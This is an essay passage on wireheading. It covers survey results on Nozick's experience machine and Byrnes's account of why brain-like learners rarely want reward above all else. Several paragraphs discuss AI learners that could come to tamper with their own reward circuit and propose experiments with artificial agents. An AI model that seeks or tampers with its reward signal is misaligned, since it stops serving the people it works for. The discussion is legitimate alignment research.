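The machine goes further than a headset because its users forget that they are using it. Like the robot's plan to erase its memory of the photograph, it looks best to someone who scores plans by the beliefs they will hold afterwards. Tomasik thinks people refuse because they judge the machine by their present beliefs and values. It would satisfy the part of their values that concerns their own happiness, but they could no longer look after their children and friends or contribute to society. Once inside, they wouldn't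 be troubled by this, because they would think everything was fine.

Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In a 2014 paper, Dan Weijers reported that 84% of the students he asked refused. But they might have been reluctant to give up the life they already had, whether or not it was real. Philosophers call this the status-quo objection.

Felipe De Brigard had tested it in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that, by mistake, they had spent their whole life so far in an experience machine. They could stay connected or return to their real life. Different groups received different information about that life.

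| What the students learned about their real life | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The prison row is a poor test, since almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The other two rows are more of a problem for Nozick. If contact with reality mattered as much as his argument suggests, large majorities should have chosen to leave, especially in the Monaco row.

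Weijers tried to eliminate the effect of the status quo. His students chose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent about half of his time in a machine and half in reality, so neither option would simply continue his current life. About 55% chose the machine. This control is imperfect because people may give more weight to comfort when they decide for somebody else. Still, around 45% chose reality even though the machine offered better experiences, which is hard to explain if only experiences count.

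So the 84% overstates how many people value reality for its own sake. The rest weren't necessarily irrational. A woman who loves her husband has a reason to stay out of the machine, and if she learned instead that he was part of a machine, she might still not want to lose him. In both cases she is attached to something in her model of the world, and that attachment would make her keep the life she has. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the machine. The pill wouldn't cut them off from the world, so much of the resistance to the machine seems to be about the disconnection rather than the artificial pleasure.

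All these answers are hypothetical, since nobody has had to act on them. They are evidence about the standard people use to judge plans when they stop to think.

### Why people seldom want reward above all else

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, offers an explanation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). He describes a learner as having two parts. One is an agent that uses its desires to choose plans. The other is a simple process, which he calls a demon, that edits those desires whenever the reward is higher or lower than they implied. The demon understands nothing about the world, so it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time.

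Desires therefore attach to concepts in the agent's world model, such as candy or friendship. If the agent is clever enough to have a concept of reward, the demon may sometimes give credit to that concept too, so Byrnes expects a *weak wireheading drive*, a wish for more reward when other things are equal. He thinks almost everyone has this drive, but almost nobody has a *strong wireheading drive*, a wish for reward and nothing else. He cautions that pleasure and the brain's reward signal may not be the same thing.

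Two features of learning limit how much credit the concept of reward receives. First, if credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the prediction error, the reward signal itself arrives too late to receive much. The second feature is one that Byrnes calls "finders keepers" and connects with blocking. Suppose a girl has learned to expect a reward of 1 from candy, and that is what it brings her. Years later, she reads that certain neurons fire whenever she eats candy. Her estimate for the candy and the neurons together is 1 + 0 and the reward is 1, so the error is 0. The neurons get no credit, and she goes on wanting candy.

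Finders keepers protects her less well if the candy is an imperfect guide. Say that one piece in five is stale and brings no reward, while the neurons fire only for the good ones. She expects 0.8 from every piece, so each good piece leaves an error of +0.2 just when the neurons are active. If she could perceive them in time, they would gain a little credit at every good piece, and after enough candy they would have all of it:

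$$w(\text{candy}) = 0, \qquad w(\text{neurons}) = 1$$

A concept that tracks reward exactly will eventually displace concepts that track it roughly. Timing may be most of what prevents this in people, because nobody can observe their own reward signal before it has taken effect.

People judge plans they haven't tried by their present desires, which change through experience but very little through hearsay. Cocaine therefore tempts people who have used it much more than people who have only read about it. Byrnes, who has never taken it, is sure that it would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved. This makes a person resemble an observation-utility agent, except that experience keeps changing the function the person uses to judge plans.

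Byrnes also argues that a strong drive is easy to avoid, because something other than reward only needs to have received credit at some point. This is true by his definition, but it is little help in predicting behaviour. An addict who loves his children has only a weak drive in this sense, yet he may still spend their rent on cocaine. Behaviour depends on how large the desire for reward is relative to other desires, and direct experience can make it large.

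### Learning or evolution

Others doubt that learning within a lifetime is enough to make a learner care about the real thing. They argue that a learner cares about the right things only within a narrow range of intelligence, which it passes through as it gets smarter. Suppose it enjoys seeing someone press a button. A simple learner will be just as happy with a video of the button, while a smarter one cares about the real button. A still smarter one realizes that a wire connects the button to its own reward circuit, and starts to want the wire. On this account, people avoid that last stage because part of the learning happened through evolution, which left them with an inborn concern for the real thing.

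Byrnes replies that no reward follows the video, so the learner finds out that the video isn't what it wanted. He adds that a learner that already loves something else, like Turner's trash robot, has a reason to leave its reward circuit alone. He agrees that wireheading is an attractor for anyone who has tried it. The disagreement is about whether a learner without special protection would try it in the first place.

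Byrnes himself credits evolution with the reward signals and the learning rules. Tomasik adds that animals which faked their rewards would have left fewer descendants, and that if a drug were common enough in an animal's surroundings, evolution would favour animals that didn't find it very rewarding. Boredom and satiety stop an animal from exploiting a single source of reward to the point of collapse. People also can't change their beliefs at will, because deliberate control has no direct connection to where the brain stores them. But these protections are different from an inborn concern for reality, and some of them don't work when an electrode supplies the reward, as with Olds's hypothalamic rats, which showed no satiety.

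Trying a drug doesn't always lead to dependence. In the National Comorbidity Survey, a large American study from the early 1990s, about 17% of those who had ever used cocaine had become dependent on it. Competing desires could explain why the others did not, as Byrnes would expect, but so could inborn limits on how rewarding the drug is, and the figure is consistent with either explanation.

Experiments on people also have trouble separating these explanations, because every participant has an evolved brain. Artificial learners don't, so they would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could train agents with world models on a task, then let them infer, without trying it, that a certain action would raise their reward signal. If they still preferred the task as their world models improved, that would favor Byrnes's account. If they pursued the signal as soon as they understood it, learning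 alone would not explain the human reluctance. The experimenter could also let some agents perceive their reward signal before they learned the task. Finders keepers predicts that these agents would value the signal more. The stale candy example suggests that the difference would fade with long training, provided the agents could perceive the signal early enough for it to receive credit.

The most useful evidence from people would come from those with few attachments to lose. If people are reluctant to enter the machine because they are attached to particular people and projects, someone who has just moved to a new city should be less reluctant than someone with a family there, and someone who grew up inside the machine should mostly want to stay. An inborn concern for reality should instead appear early in childhood and in every culture, and should make even someone who grew up inside want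 to leave. About half of De Brigard's students said they would stay, which is closer to the first pattern, but they were only imagining the situation.
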